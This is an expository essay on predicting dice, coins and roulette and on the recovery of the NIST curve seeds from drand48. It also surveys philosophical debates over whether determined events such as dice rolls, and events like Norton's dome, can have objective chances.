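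A Greek team tried to predict the motion of real dice from film, without using the equations of motion. They dropped or threw a 4-gram die into a wooden box 123 times and filmed it from above at 120 frames a second. One program predicted the die's orientation a moment later from a weighted combination of the latest twenty frames. Another searched the other throws for a similar stretch and copied what had happened next. The first program gave fairly good predictions about a tenth of a second ahead, and did better than always predicting the average for up to about a second and a half. The second did worse than assuming that the die would stay as it was. The first method also gave good predictions of rainfall about ten minutes ahead and of wind speed about an hour ahead.

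These windows depend on the camera and the method as much as on the die. Someone with faster film and a model of the bounces could presumably predict the result earlier.

### A coin caught in the hand

A coin that lands in the palm does not bounce, and its basins are simple enough to draw. In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an ideal coin with no thickness that turns end over end about a horizontal axis. A coin that leaves the hand at upward speed *u* and returns to the same height is in the air for 2*u*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 2.4 metres per second, the flight lasts 0.49 seconds and the coin rises about 29 centimetres.

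A coin that makes *f* revolutions per second turns 2*uf*/*g* times during the flight. If it starts heads up, it lands heads up when that number differs from a whole number by less than a quarter, and tails up otherwise.

| Revolutions per second | Turns in the air | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18.59 | tails |
| 39 | 19.08 | heads |
| 40 | 19.57 | tails |

Spinning the coin one revolution per second faster adds almost exactly half a turn, which reverses the result. At 38 revolutions per second, launching it 6.5 centimetres per second faster also adds half a turn. Either change is an increase of less than 3 percent.

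A machine can toss a coin more consistently than people do. According to TPR's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), the statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical coin flipper, and a coin it launched in exactly the same way always landed the same way.

On a graph of launch speed against spin, heads and tails form alternating curved strips. The strips are wide at low speeds and spins, where someone with a steady hand might manage to keep the tosses inside one, and they get thinner as speed and spin increase. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, recount Keller's proof that the toss becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

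### Why a coin favours the side it started on

Real coins also wobble, because most people spin them slightly, like a frisbee, as they flip them. In Keller's toss, which has no wobble, an arrow sticking straight out of the heads side would swing through a full vertical circle and point upwards half the time. With the wobble, the arrow moves around a smaller, tilted circle that still passes through its starting position. If it started out pointing up, it points up more than half the time, so the coin is more likely to land with the starting side up.

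The size of the bias depends on the axis that the arrow circles around. In Keller's toss this axis lies in the plane of the coin. If it tips out of that plane by an angle *δ* of up to 45 degrees, Yong and Mahadevan's equations imply that a thin coin tossed hard lands on its starting side with probability

1/2 + arcsin(tan<sup>2</sup> *δ*) ÷ π.

The chance that the coin lands on the side it started on is 50.2 percent for an angle of 5 degrees, 51 percent for 10 degrees, and 61 percent for 30 degrees. At 45 degrees the coin never turns over, so it always lands on that side.

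Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery developed this account of the wobble. They estimated how much people's tosses wobble from high-speed film of 27 flips and from coins with ribbons attached, and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51 percent of the time. Most older experiments could not test this because they had not recorded which side was up at the start. Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku did keep track of the starting side in a set of 40,000 tosses. Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 51.2 percent of the time. Ku always started with tails up and got tails 50.1 percent of the time.

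*Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 coin tosses, which settled most of the doubt about whether coins favour the side they start on. Forty-eight people, nearly all of them co-authors, tossed coins of 44 kinds, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 percent (95 percent interval 50.6 to 50.9). They landed heads 50.0 percent of the time, and no kind of coin clearly favoured heads or tails.

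The bias varied widely between people. One person's coins landed on the starting side 48.7 percent of the time, and another's 60.1 percent. By the wobble formula, a steady 60.1 percent would need an axis tipped by about 29 degrees, a visibly poor toss. The four people with the highest rates each made fewer than 4,000 tosses. Without them the overall figure falls to 50.6 percent, but the bias is still clear.

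The bias also faded as people went on tossing. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that it began at about 51.5 percent and that some 10,000 tosses might be enough to remove it. Practice may make tosses less wobbly, though the researchers cannot rule out tiredness or waning attention as the cause. The tossers also knew what the experiment was testing, so some could have steered their results, even unconsciously. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, since the results match the 51 percent predicted years earlier. That match is hard to explain by steering, but a trial with people who did not know the purpose would be better evidence.

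In a run of a hundred tosses, each toss after the first began with the side that had just landed up. Successive results therefore agree 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the repeating coin. Each toss still has about 0.9998 bits of entropy, but a gambler can use the bias. According to Bartoš and colleagues, someone who sees which side is up at the start and bets a dollar on it a thousand times will gain 19 dollars on average. For someone who cannot see the coin, the same tosses are an even bet. The researchers recommend hiding the starting side when a lot depends on the toss.

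### Roulette

A roulette ball is easier to predict than a die for most of its path. The croupier spins the wheel one way and sends the ball the other way around a raised rim. Friction slows the ball at a nearly constant rate, and at a certain speed gravity pulls it away from the rim. It then rolls down to a ring of metal deflectors, drops onto the turning wheel and bounces among the dividers between the 37 pockets. Casinos traditionally take bets until some time after the ball starts moving, so a player can time the ball before betting.

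On a level table, a roulette ball leaves the rim at the same speed every time, however hard the croupier launched it. If the rim has radius *r* and the track slopes at an angle *α*, the ball leaves when the square of its angular speed falls to (*g*/*r*) tan *α*. Someone who has measured the ball's speed and how quickly it is slowing can calculate when it will leave the rim and where the wheel will be by then.

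Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, tried this on a casino-grade wheel. They timed the ball and the wheel by hand as each passed a fixed point, and picked the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. At casino odds, that success rate would give a profit of 18 percent of the money bet, whereas random bets lose 2.7 percent on average. But 22 spins is a small sample. Small and Tse put the probability of doing this well by luck at under 0.15, though the probability of 13 or more correct guesses works out to about 0.22. They named the exact pocket in three spins, which is better evidence because luck would produce three or more such hits only about one time in fifty.

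They also mounted a camera above the wheel and predicted 700 spins. The ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would easily explain, and unusually rarely in a pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it, which the ball could reach only by bouncing backwards. Measured from the predicted pocket, 30 of the 37 positions had results within the range that chance produces 90% of the time. Chance alone would put about four outside that range, so the seven that fell outside are weak evidence taken together. The excess at the predicted pocket is stronger evidence, because a working method should favour that pocket.

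Gamblers had tried similar methods long before. Edward Thorp described one in 1969, and later revealed that he had worked on it with Claude Shannon. Thorp found that about a third of the wheels he studied in Las Vegas were tilted enough to make the ball leave the rim mainly on one side, which makes prediction much easier. He claimed an expected profit of 15 percent on such wheels, and 44 percent with a pocket-sized computer. In 1977 and 1978 the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe to the casinos of Las Vegas. In 2004 police in London arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, but the gamblers had broken no law and kept the money.

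The shoe computer and the camera method both predict only part of the ball's path to the pocket. Small and Tse calculate its motion as far as the deflectors and use probabilities for the rest. This is enough for a player to profit, because it shows which pockets are more likely.

### Computer generators

Programmers call a computer's random-number function a pseudorandom generator, and its starting value the seed. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives

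7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4,

and then 7 again, after which the whole list repeats. The numbers look jumbled at first, but odd and even alternate all the way through, which a simple test would catch.

Practical generators use much larger numbers. A widely available one called drand48 multiplies its current number by 25,214,903,917, adds 11, and keeps the last 48 binary digits. The list repeats after 2<sup>48</sup> steps. Programmers rely on being able to replay such a list exactly, for example to rerun a simulation and find an error in it. They need only keep the seed, because a whole number can be copied without error, whereas repeating a die roll would require reproducing twelve numbers to very high accuracy.

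A fixed rule cannot add uncertainty to what the seed contains. If someone knows only that a programmer seeded drand48 with the time in seconds at some point in a two-year period, the output has at most 26 bits of entropy, even if it runs to a million digits, because two years contain about 63 million seconds. A throw of twenty ordinary dice has 51.7 bits. The laws of motion may determine the dice as completely as the rule determines the digits, but an onlooker has far more possible outcomes to consider with the dice.

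### Seeds that nobody could explain

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the internet's traffic. They are equations of the form *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 3*x* + *b* in a special arithmetic. For each curve, the standard lists a string of 160 binary digits, which a scrambling function turns into the number *b*. The strings came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain them. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every *b* should be secure as far as anyone knows, but in principle someone could pick one that weakens the encryption. People had reason to worry, because the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

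Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled that the strings came from scrambling a humorous English sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Nobody could find a sentence that produced the strings. In October 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the strings are instead the output of drand48 seeded with the clock time.

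*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the procedure, which Valsorda reprogrammed to check the claim. The program passed the current time, in seconds since the start of 1970, to drand48 and took bytes from it one at a time. Each group of twenty bytes was a candidate, and the program rejected any that did not give a valid curve. For P-256, the most familiar curve, the time was 871,696,354 (01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997), and the published string is the 1,842nd candidate. Anyone can now reproduce the string by running the program from that number.

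The strings had looked patternless for 26 years, which shows the limits of judging a process by its record. Valsorda lists ten published strings, or 1,600 binary digits. A short program can rebuild them all from 310 digits, made up of six 30-digit clock readings and ten 13-digit positions in the output. By Kolmogorov's standard the strings were therefore probably never random, but nobody could show this until someone found the short description. According to Cook, finding it took a lot of trial and error by computer and some cleverness about which recipes to try.

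The strings had to be random only in the sense that nobody had chosen them for a hidden purpose. They did not need to be unpredictable, since NIST published them. Using the clock to generate them is reassuring on the first point, even though it determines every digit. Valsorda estimates that if the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen valid candidates after it, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to aim for a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits. The program produced about twice as many valid strings as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good reason why half are missing.

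### Calculating one outcome and calculating the odds

Kinney and colleagues simulated rolls of weighted dice to find the share that ended on each face, not to predict any real roll. Finding that share requires a realistic spread of starting conditions, but those conditions do not have to come from real throws.

The spread can make a large difference. Suppose someone wants a coin thick enough to land on its edge one time in three. According to an anecdote that Yong and Mahadevan repeat, John von Neumann solved this almost as soon as he heard it. His answer, a thickness of 0.354 times the diameter, is right if the coin is equally likely to be turned in any direction when it lands. But a coin tossed end over end, as in Keller's analysis, passes only through the positions on one circle. Yong and Mahadevan calculate that such a coin needs a thickness of 0.577 times its diameter. On their formula,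 von Neumann's coin tossed in this way would land on its edge only about 22 percent of the time. Both calculations are correct for their own spread of starts. (Why ordinary throws vary in a way that keeps the odds steady, and whether such odds are real chances, are further questions.)

Calculating one particular throw requires that throw's own starting numbers, not a spread of them. If Newton's laws fully describe dice, a program with the exact numbers could simulate any throw. But no one has exact numbers, and computers round them off, so a simulation of a real throw is strictly a simulation of a very similar throw. Whether that is good enough depends on how close the start is to the edge of its basin, the set of starting conditions that lead to the same face. A simulation that gets most throws right will still get a few near the boundaries wrong, and it may not be obvious which ones.

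A prediction also has to arrive in time. The shoe computer was useful only if it finished before the croupier stopped taking bets. The elliptic-curve strings are an extreme case, because anyone can now reproduce them exactly, but 29 years after they were generated. To predict them on 15 August 1997, someone who knew the whole program would also have needed to know the second at which an engineer would start it, which drand48 does not determine.

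## Whether a determined event can have a real chance

On the cardboard seesaw, the die with two weighted corners comes to rest on a given heavy face about 27 percent of the time. If Newton's laws fully describe the die, each roll could have ended in only one way, so it is unclear what the 27 percent describes. Yet such figures are reliable enough to bet on. According to a story that Small and Tse retell, an English mechanic named Jagger took six assistants to Monte Carlo in 1873 and recorded the spins at six roulette tables for five weeks. Each wheel had its own bias. Jagger won steadily until the casino moved them between tables, and won again once he learned to tell the wheels apart.

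A good explanation of why such odds are steady goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. It does not settle whether the odds are real chances or only sensible degrees of belief for people who cannot measure the throw.

### Poincaré's wheel

Poincaré imagined a roulette wheel with no ball and many narrow sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it, and the colour that stops at a fixed pointer wins. His argument, now known as the method of arbitrary functions, has four steps.

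1. The starting speed fixes how far the wheel turns, and so fixes the colour. If friction takes 0.1 revolutions per second off the speed every second, a wheel that starts at *v* revolutions per second turns 5*v*<sup>2</sup> times before it stops. At 0.9 revolutions per second, that is 4.05 turns.
2. The possible starting speeds therefore form alternating red and black bands. With 36 sectors, a band near 0.9 is about 0.003 wide, so a spin that is a third of a percent faster gives the other colour.
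3. People do not spin at the same speed every time. Imagine a curve whose height shows how likely each speed is. The probability of red is the share of the area under the curve that lies over red bands.
4. If the curve is smooth and the bands are narrow, its height barely changes between a red band and the black band beside it. Each red band then has nearly the same area as its neighbour, and red gets about half the total, whatever the overall shape of the curve.

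If the curve has a single peak, the probabilities of red and black cannot differ by more than the probability of the most likely band. So the narrower the sectors, the less the shape of the curve affects the probabilities of red and black.

Suppose that two people always make the wheel turn between three and five times. One usually spins hard, so the probability rises steadily from zero at three turns to its highest value at five. The other usually spins gently, and the probability falls steadily over the same range. If every full turn begins with a black sector at the pointer, they get red this often:

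| Sectors on the wheel | Hard spinner | Gentle spinner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 6 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| 12 | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| 36 | 50.7% | 49.3% |

With two sectors, the odds depend heavily on who spins. With 36, it would take thousands of spins to tell the two people apart.

The same reasoning gives stable odds that are uneven. If each red sector is three times as wide as the black one beside it, the ranges of speed that give red are also about three times as wide as those that give black, so red comes up about 75 percent of the time. With 18 sectors of each colour, the hard spinner gets red 75.5 percent of the time and the gentle one 74.5 percent.

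Shen's *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) applies this argument to a lopsided die. The starting conditions that lead to each face lie close together in thin layers, so each face has nearly the same odds whatever the spread of starting conditions, as long as the spread does not change abruptly. Adding a weight changes those odds. In principle one could therefore calculate a loaded die's odds from the laws of mechanics, though Shen thought that a proof would be difficult and that probably nobody had found one. The argument is weaker for gentle throws, because the layers are thick when a die hardly bounces, and the odds then depend on how people throw it.

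### What the argument assumes

Poincaré's argument requires the starting speeds to vary, with a distribution that does not rise and fall in step with the bands of speed that give each colour. The speeds need not be equally likely, and nobody has to know their distribution. A machine that always launched the wheel at exactly the same speed would always get the same colour. Poincaré also assumed that nobody could measure the speed finely enough to predict the colour.

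Newton's laws do not guarantee a smooth spread. They are consistent with a history in which every spin of every wheel fell in a red band. Shen illustrates the problem with a toy system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the number doubles, then drops by 1 if the result is 1 or more. An observer writes 0 whenever the number is below one half and 1 otherwise. For nearly every starting number the record looks like a series of coin tosses, but it is just the binary digits of the starting number, so any disorder in the record was already in that number.

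So the method turns odds for the spin into odds for the colour, but it cannot produce odds from the laws alone. If the colour has a chance, that chance comes from one the spin already had.

### The Principal Principle

Both sides of the dispute rely on the Principal Principle, the rule that known chances should set credences. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis works out its exact form from questions about a coin scheduled to be tossed at noon.

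Suppose a coin will be tossed at noon, and a person is sure that the chance of heads is 50 percent. The person then learns that the coin's centre of mass is off to one side and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Most people would now doubt that the chance is 50 percent, but anyone who remained sure of it should still have a credence of 50 percent in heads, because the new evidence bears on the toss only by bearing on the chance. If a reliable witness reports in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, credence in heads should rise to nearly 100 percent, even though the chance just before noon was 50 percent.

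People who are unsure of the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. Someone might have a credence of 27 percent that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 22 percent that it is 35 percent, and 51 percent that it is 80 percent. Their credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 50 + 0.22 × 35 + 0.51 × 80 = 62 percent.

Lewis calls the record of earlier tosses admissible evidence, because it affects what one should expect only by affecting what one should think the chance is. The witness's report is inadmissible, because it bears on the outcome directly. His Principal Principle is

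C(A | XE) = x.

Here A is an outcome, X is the proposition that A's chance at a certain time is x, and E is any admissible evidence consistent with X. C is the credences a reasonable person would have before any evidence. The formula means that such a person should believe A to degree x after learning X and E.

### The case against chance in a determined world

Lewis thought that real coin tosses involve chance, partly because air resistance depends on chemical bonds between the coin and the air that form and break by chance. But he held that in a deterministic world every chance would be 0 or 1. He wrote that reconciling determinism with any other chance "can't be done".

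Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, remarks that Lewis gave little reason for this, and neither did the philosopher Karl Popper, who agreed with him. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, gave detailed reasons, one of which uses Lewis's own principle. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, sets out that argument before attacking it. For a die just leaving the cup, it goes like this:

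1. The complete state of the world at that moment is admissible evidence, and so are the laws of nature, since neither includes news from the future.
2. If the roll is determined, the state and the laws together entail a particular face, say a four.
3. Anyone with this evidence should therefore be certain of a four.
4. By the Principal Principle, a person who knows the state, the laws and the chances that follow from them should have a credence in a four equal to its chance.
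5. So the chance of a four was 1, and the chance of every other face was 0.

Nobody at the table has this evidence, so the players use a probability of one sixth. On this view, that probability measures how little they know about the throw.

Schaffer also argues from possibility. If a five has some chance of coming up, there must be a possible world with the same laws and the same history up to now in which the die lands on five. For a die that is determined to land on four, no such world exists. Schaffer concludes that in a deterministic world only probabilities of 0 and 1 can qualify as chances.

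### Odds over the first state of the universe

Loewer doubts that probabilities could explain what physicists use them to explain if they only measured ignorance. An ice cube in warm water melts, but Newton's laws alone do not guarantee it, because some exact arrangements of the molecules would make the ice cube grow and the water get warmer. Physicists explain the melting by saying that these arrangements are extremely improbable. If that probability were only somebody's credence, it would not explain the melting, because ice melts whatever people believe.

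Loewer finds a better answer in Lewis's own theory of laws. Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. A full list of a million coin tosses is informative but very long. "Independent tosses with a probability of one half" is short, and fits the list better than any other short description. On this theory, if the best description includes a statement about probabilities, those probabilities are chances.

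Following the philosopher David Albert, Loewer proposes a description made up of Newton's laws, a statement that the universe began in a state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered state), and a uniform probability distribution over the exact states it could then have been in. The distribution adds little complexity, and together with the other two parts it yields nearly all of thermodynamics, including the melting of ice. It therefore plausibly belongs in the best description. Because it concerns only how the universe began, it does not conflict with laws that determine everything afterwards. Loewer concludes that Lewis was wrong about what his own theory implied.

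Someone who accepts this distribution and then learns everything visible about a throw of a die should still spread their credence evenly over the exact states that fit what is visible. That spread is presumably smooth enough for Poincaré's argument to apply, in which case the die has its usual odds.

Eagle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that no chance process selected the universe's first state from a range of candidates. The way it began seems to be a brute fact. Even if the first state were a matter of chance, every later state would follow from it with certainty, so the roll itself would still not happen by chance. Loewer admits that a pattern found throughout the universe seems to need an explanation, and that a distribution over first states has none. But he thinks people demand chances that produce events because they picture laws as commands that nature obeys.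 On Lewis's theory, laws only summarise what happens.

Schaffer also objects that Newton's laws plus the exact first state entail every detail of history, so a description containing them would be more informative than Loewer's and would leave no room for probabilities. It is unclear how simple this description is, because the exact first state could count as one extra statement or as infinitely many. Glynn replies that the description is less informative than it seems, because it entails the result of each roll but does not describe what tends to happen when people roll dice.

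If chances summarise events, they also depend partly on the future, which conflicts with the Principal Principle. A coin with a one-half chance of heads has a tiny chance of landing heads on its next million tosses. But if that happened to a coin that had been tossed only a few times before, the best summary would give heads a chance close to 1. So anyone who knows that the chance is one half can rule out the million heads, yet the principle requires them to give that outcome some credence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and others amended the principle for this reason, and the amended version gives practically the same answer for ordinary tosses.

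### Chances at one level of description

Glynn uses an example from genetics to argue that determined events can have real chances. Suppose a breeder crosses two pea plants that each carry one gene version for round peas and one for wrinkled, and one for yellow peas and one for green. By Mendel's laws, the offspring has a 3/16 chance of having round green peas. If the world is deterministic, the exact state of every molecule at the time of the crossing already determines the peas' shape and color, so the laws of physics give a chance of 1 or 0. Glynn accepts both numbers, 3/16 at the level of genetics and 1 or 0 at the level of physics. Chances vary with time, as they do for Lewis's walker in the labyrinth, and in Glynn's view they also vary with the level of the laws used.

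This undermines the first step of Schaffer's argument from credence. As the philosopher Carl Hoefer had pointed out, a complete state that entails a four gives a great deal of information about the roll that does not come through its chance. It is therefore inadmissible by Lewis's own definition. For someone who knows only the kind of facts that genetics deals with, 0.1875 is the right credence, as the Principal Principle requires.

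Glynn thinks the argument from possibility demands too much. A forecaster can give a hurricane a 35 percent chance of hitting southern Florida without having an opinion on whether the exact state of the atmosphere allows it. Glynn also imagines a pea plant that will have round green peas unless an extremely improbable quantum event occurs. Mendel's laws give it a 0.8125 chance of having some other kind. On Schaffer's principle, this number is a genuine chance only because the quantum event is possible. If the event were impossible, the chance would drop from 0.8125 to 0, which Glynn finds implausible.

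But Glynn concedes that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history should probably rely on the physics. If better-informed people should discard the 0.1875, it is hard to see how that number differs from a measure of ignorance.

List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, try to draw that line. A higher-level description lumps many exact states together. In one of their examples, a quantity can follow any of five paths, and its exact value at any time determines the rest of its path. When they round the values to whole numbers, all five paths are the same until the ninth moment, and then they separate. So the same rounded past can have several futures, and the process is undetermined at the rounded level. The description "shaken in a cup and thrown across the table" likewise covers countless exact throws, which between them land on all six faces.

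List and Pivato count a probability as purely epistemic, meaning that it only reflects ignorance, if it would become 0 or 1 for someone who knew the complete past. Halfway through a recording of an old football match, a viewer may give a probability of two thirds that the home side won. Anyone who knew the whole history of football would already know the result, so this probability only reflects the viewer's ignorance. The same knowledge would not settle who wins tomorrow's match. At the level of cups and tables, complete knowledge of the past does not settle a roll of a die either, so its probability of one sixth can be a chance. List and Pivato think it is a category mistake to object that the exact positions of the molecules do settle the roll, because chances at this level are defined only for events at this level.

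This view needs a reason to stay at one level of description. Almost anything would have chances under a coarse enough description, including the output of a computer's random-number function if the description left out the seed. List and Pivato mainly have in mind levels that sciences use, such as genetics, which would exclude arbitrary ones. But a die has no such clear level. There are any number of descriptions between "thrown from a cup" and the twelve exact starting numbers, each a little more precise than the last. As the description gets more precise, the probability of a four shifts from one sixth towards 0 or 1, and no particular point on the way seems to separate chance from ignorance.

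### What each side says about the die

Part of the dispute is about what "chance" means. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, distinguishes two conceptions. Some philosophers, including Schaffer, take a chance to be a tendency in the physical set-up that helps bring about the outcome. On this view, a determined die has a tendency only towards the face it will land on. Others think chances depend on patterns of events and on the best theory of those patterns, and dice do show patterns. Lewis held this second view, so it is surprising that he denied that determined events can have chances.

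In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) defends a simpler version of the pattern view, on which a probability is the frequency that an outcome settles at when people repeat an experiment under similar conditions. If people throw a fair die from a cup, the frequency of fours settles at about one sixth, whereas a machine that repeated one throw exactly would get a four every time or never. Anyone can check both frequencies, whether or not determinism is true. But Lewis thought that a coin has a chance of landing heads even if nobody ever tosses another like it, which a frequency view has trouble accounting for.

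Lewis and Schaffer hold that if a die is determined to land on four, the chance of a four was 1 before the die left the cup, and one sixth was just a sensible credence. Loewer thinks the one sixth follows from a law about how the universe began. For Glynn, and for List and Pivato, one sixth is the chance at the level of cups and tables, and 1 is the chance at a lower level.

None of this changes how anyone should bet. All sides can agree that a player who sees only the cup should have a credence of one sixth in a four, and should bet on it only at odds better than five to one. They can also agree that a player who has measured the throw well enough to calculate the result should bet on that result instead, just as a roulette player who has timed the ball should ignore the usual odds. Everyone accepts long records of rolls as the evidence for the figure of one sixth, so a casino owner who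 became convinced of determinism would have no reason to change the payouts.

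## Undetermined events that have no odds

A die has steady odds even if Newton's laws determine every roll. For some other events, the laws may leave the outcome open without giving it any probability. In *The Dome*, the philosopher of physics John Norton constructs such an event within Newton's mechanics, which most people regard as the standard example of a deterministic theory.

### A mass at rest on a dome

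Norton imagines a round dome with a mass resting exactly at the top. The mass is a single point and slides without friction. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

*h* = 2*r*<sup>3/2</sup> ÷ 3*g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The surface is level at the top and gets steeper on the way down. Its steepness, meaning the drop per unit of distance along the surface, is √*r* ÷ *g*. Gravity accelerates a sliding mass by *g* times the steepness, so Newton's second law gives

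acceleration = √*r*.

At the top *r* is 0, so nothing pushes the mass sideways, and one solution is that it stays there forever. But the equation has other solutions. For any time *T*, the mass can rest at the top until *T* and then slide off in any direction, so that at a later time *t*

*r* = (*t* − *T*)<sup>4</sup> ÷ 144.

This formula implies an acceleration of (*t* − *T*)<sup>2</sup> ÷ 12. Six seconds after *T*, the mass is 9 metres from the top and accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, which is the square root of 9, as the equation requires.

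The time *T* at which the mass starts moving can be a second or a century from now. Until then, the mass has the same position and zero speed as a mass that will never move. The same complete state and laws therefore allow many futures, so when or whether the mass moves is undetermined.

Norton argues that the motion obeys Newton's first law, even though no force sets the mass going. At *T* the force and acceleration are both zero, as the law requires. At any later moment the mass is already off the top, where gravity pulls it along. *T* is the last moment of rest, and the motion has no first moment, because there is always another moment between *T* and any later one. So there is no moment at which to look for a cause that starts the motion.

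Norton makes this seem less odd by considering the motion in reverse. Suppose someone slides the mass up the dome with just enough speed to come to rest at the top. On this dome the climb takes a finite time, and the mass can then sit at the top for any length of time. Newton's laws also allow the reverse of any such motion, in which the mass sits still and then slides away. On a hemisphere the climb would take forever, so the argument fails there.

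### Why the starting time has no odds

The dome is the same all the way round, so Norton thinks it natural to give every direction the same probability. This doesn't work for the starting time *T*, even though no value of *T* is special in the solutions. If all starting times were equally likely, the mass would have the same probability of leaving in every second, without end. If that probability were above zero, however slightly, the probabilities for enough seconds would add up to more than 1. If it were zero, the probabilities for all the seconds would add up to zero, and the mass would be certain never to move.

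Some mathematicians allow probabilities that add up only over finitely many cases. The mass can then have probability zero of moving in any given second but probability 1 of moving at some time. *Indeterministic Physical Systems* (Norton 2016) shows that this rule gives contradictory results. It makes the mass certain to wait longer than a second. But nothing in the physics favours *T* over 1/*T* as a label for the starting times, and the same rule applied to 1/*T* makes it certain that 1/*T* is more than 1, which means the mass leaves within the first second.

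Unequal probabilities do work mathematically. The natural choice is the law physicists use for radioactive decay, under which a mass still on the dome always has the same chance of leaving in the next second. This law needs an average waiting time. If the average is a millisecond, the mass has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving within 7 milliseconds. If it is a thousand years, the mass has a 0.1 percent chance of leaving in the first year. Norton objects that nothing about the dome determines the average. The dome's size and the strength of gravity can be combined to give a time, about three seconds if lengths are in metres, but nothing in Newton's laws connects that time with how long the mass waits.

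Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2020), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, derive probabilities another way. They replace continuous time with infinitely short steps, which makes the motion deterministic, and let the mass start infinitely close to the top with an infinitely small speed. They then spread probability evenly over these displacements and speeds. The mass leaves immediately with probability 1, because a noticeable wait requires a speed towards the top that matches the displacement almost perfectly, and almost none of the starts meet that condition. A bell-shaped distribution of starts gives the same result.

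This is a real result, but it resembles Poincaré's argument about the wheel, which derived the odds for the colour from odds for the spin. Norton's mass has only one starting condition, exactly at the top and exactly at rest. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers accept that a different spread of starting conditions, reflecting how someone placed the mass, could give a different answer.

Newton's laws give no reason to think that counting the waiting times on many domes would reveal stable frequencies, as counting the rolls of a die does. Norton discusses an example from the philosopher of science Richard Dawid, who imagined a hundred domes on which the mass always leaves after exactly 16.8 seconds. Most people would suspect an undiscovered law, and Norton agrees that they could. But anyone still convinced that Newton's laws were the whole story would have to call it a coincidence and expect nothing in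 particular from the next dome.

According to Norton, the physics only lets us classify an event as necessary, possible or impossible. The mass may or may not leave within the first second, and neither outcome is more possible than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that people would have little reason to believe in chances if the best physical theories contained no probabilities. One can call the dome a case of lawless indeterminism because the laws and the earlier state fix no probability for the departure, even though the mass never breaks a law.

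### Objections to the dome

Norton's dome is highly idealised. The mass has no size, the surface has no friction and does not bend, and the curvature becomes infinite at the top. Malament (2007), in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, traces all the strange behaviour to this infinite curvature. If the curvature were finite and changed continuously, the position and speed of the mass would determine its later motion. On Norton's dome, the slightest push at the top makes the mass fly off the surface. Malament accepts the other idealisations, which are standard in textbooks. He thinks that whether Newton's mechanics is deterministic depends on what counts as a Newtonian system, which he finds unclear.

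Norton (2008), in a paper also called *The Dome*, replies that textbooks use tables with sharp edges, where even the slope is undefined, while the dome has a definite slope everywhere. He concedes that determinism fails only when the curvature at the top of the dome is infinite, and holds for any finite curvature, however large. But limits often behave differently from the cases that approach them. Mechanics determines the forces in a loaded beam resting on supports if the beam is even slightly elastic, but not if it is perfectly rigid, and nobody excludes rigid beams from mechanics for that reason. He suspects that critics object to the idealisations because they want to save determinism.

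The size of the mass also matters. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replace the point mass with a solid ball and find that a ball of any size, however small, stays at the top, whether it slides or rolls. The ball's centre rides above the surface, so its path has finite curvature at the top even though the dome's curvature there is infinite. If the ball were moving away, its speed near the top would be proportional to the distance its centre had travelled. Each doubling of that distance would therefore take the same time, about 0.02 seconds for a ball with a radius of one centimetre. Starting from zero distance would take infinitely many doublings, and so forever. For a point mass, the doublings nearer the top take less time, so infinitely many fit into a finite time.

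So no real ball could behave like Norton's mass. Norton had already granted this for a different reason, that quantum mechanics does not let anything be exactly at rest in an exact place. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) classes the dome's indeterminism as possible according to classical mechanics but not empirically possible, because it disappears when the idealisations are relaxed. That seems fair. Norton offers the dome as evidence about what Newton's theory implies, and a theory can have implications for point masses even if no point masses exist.

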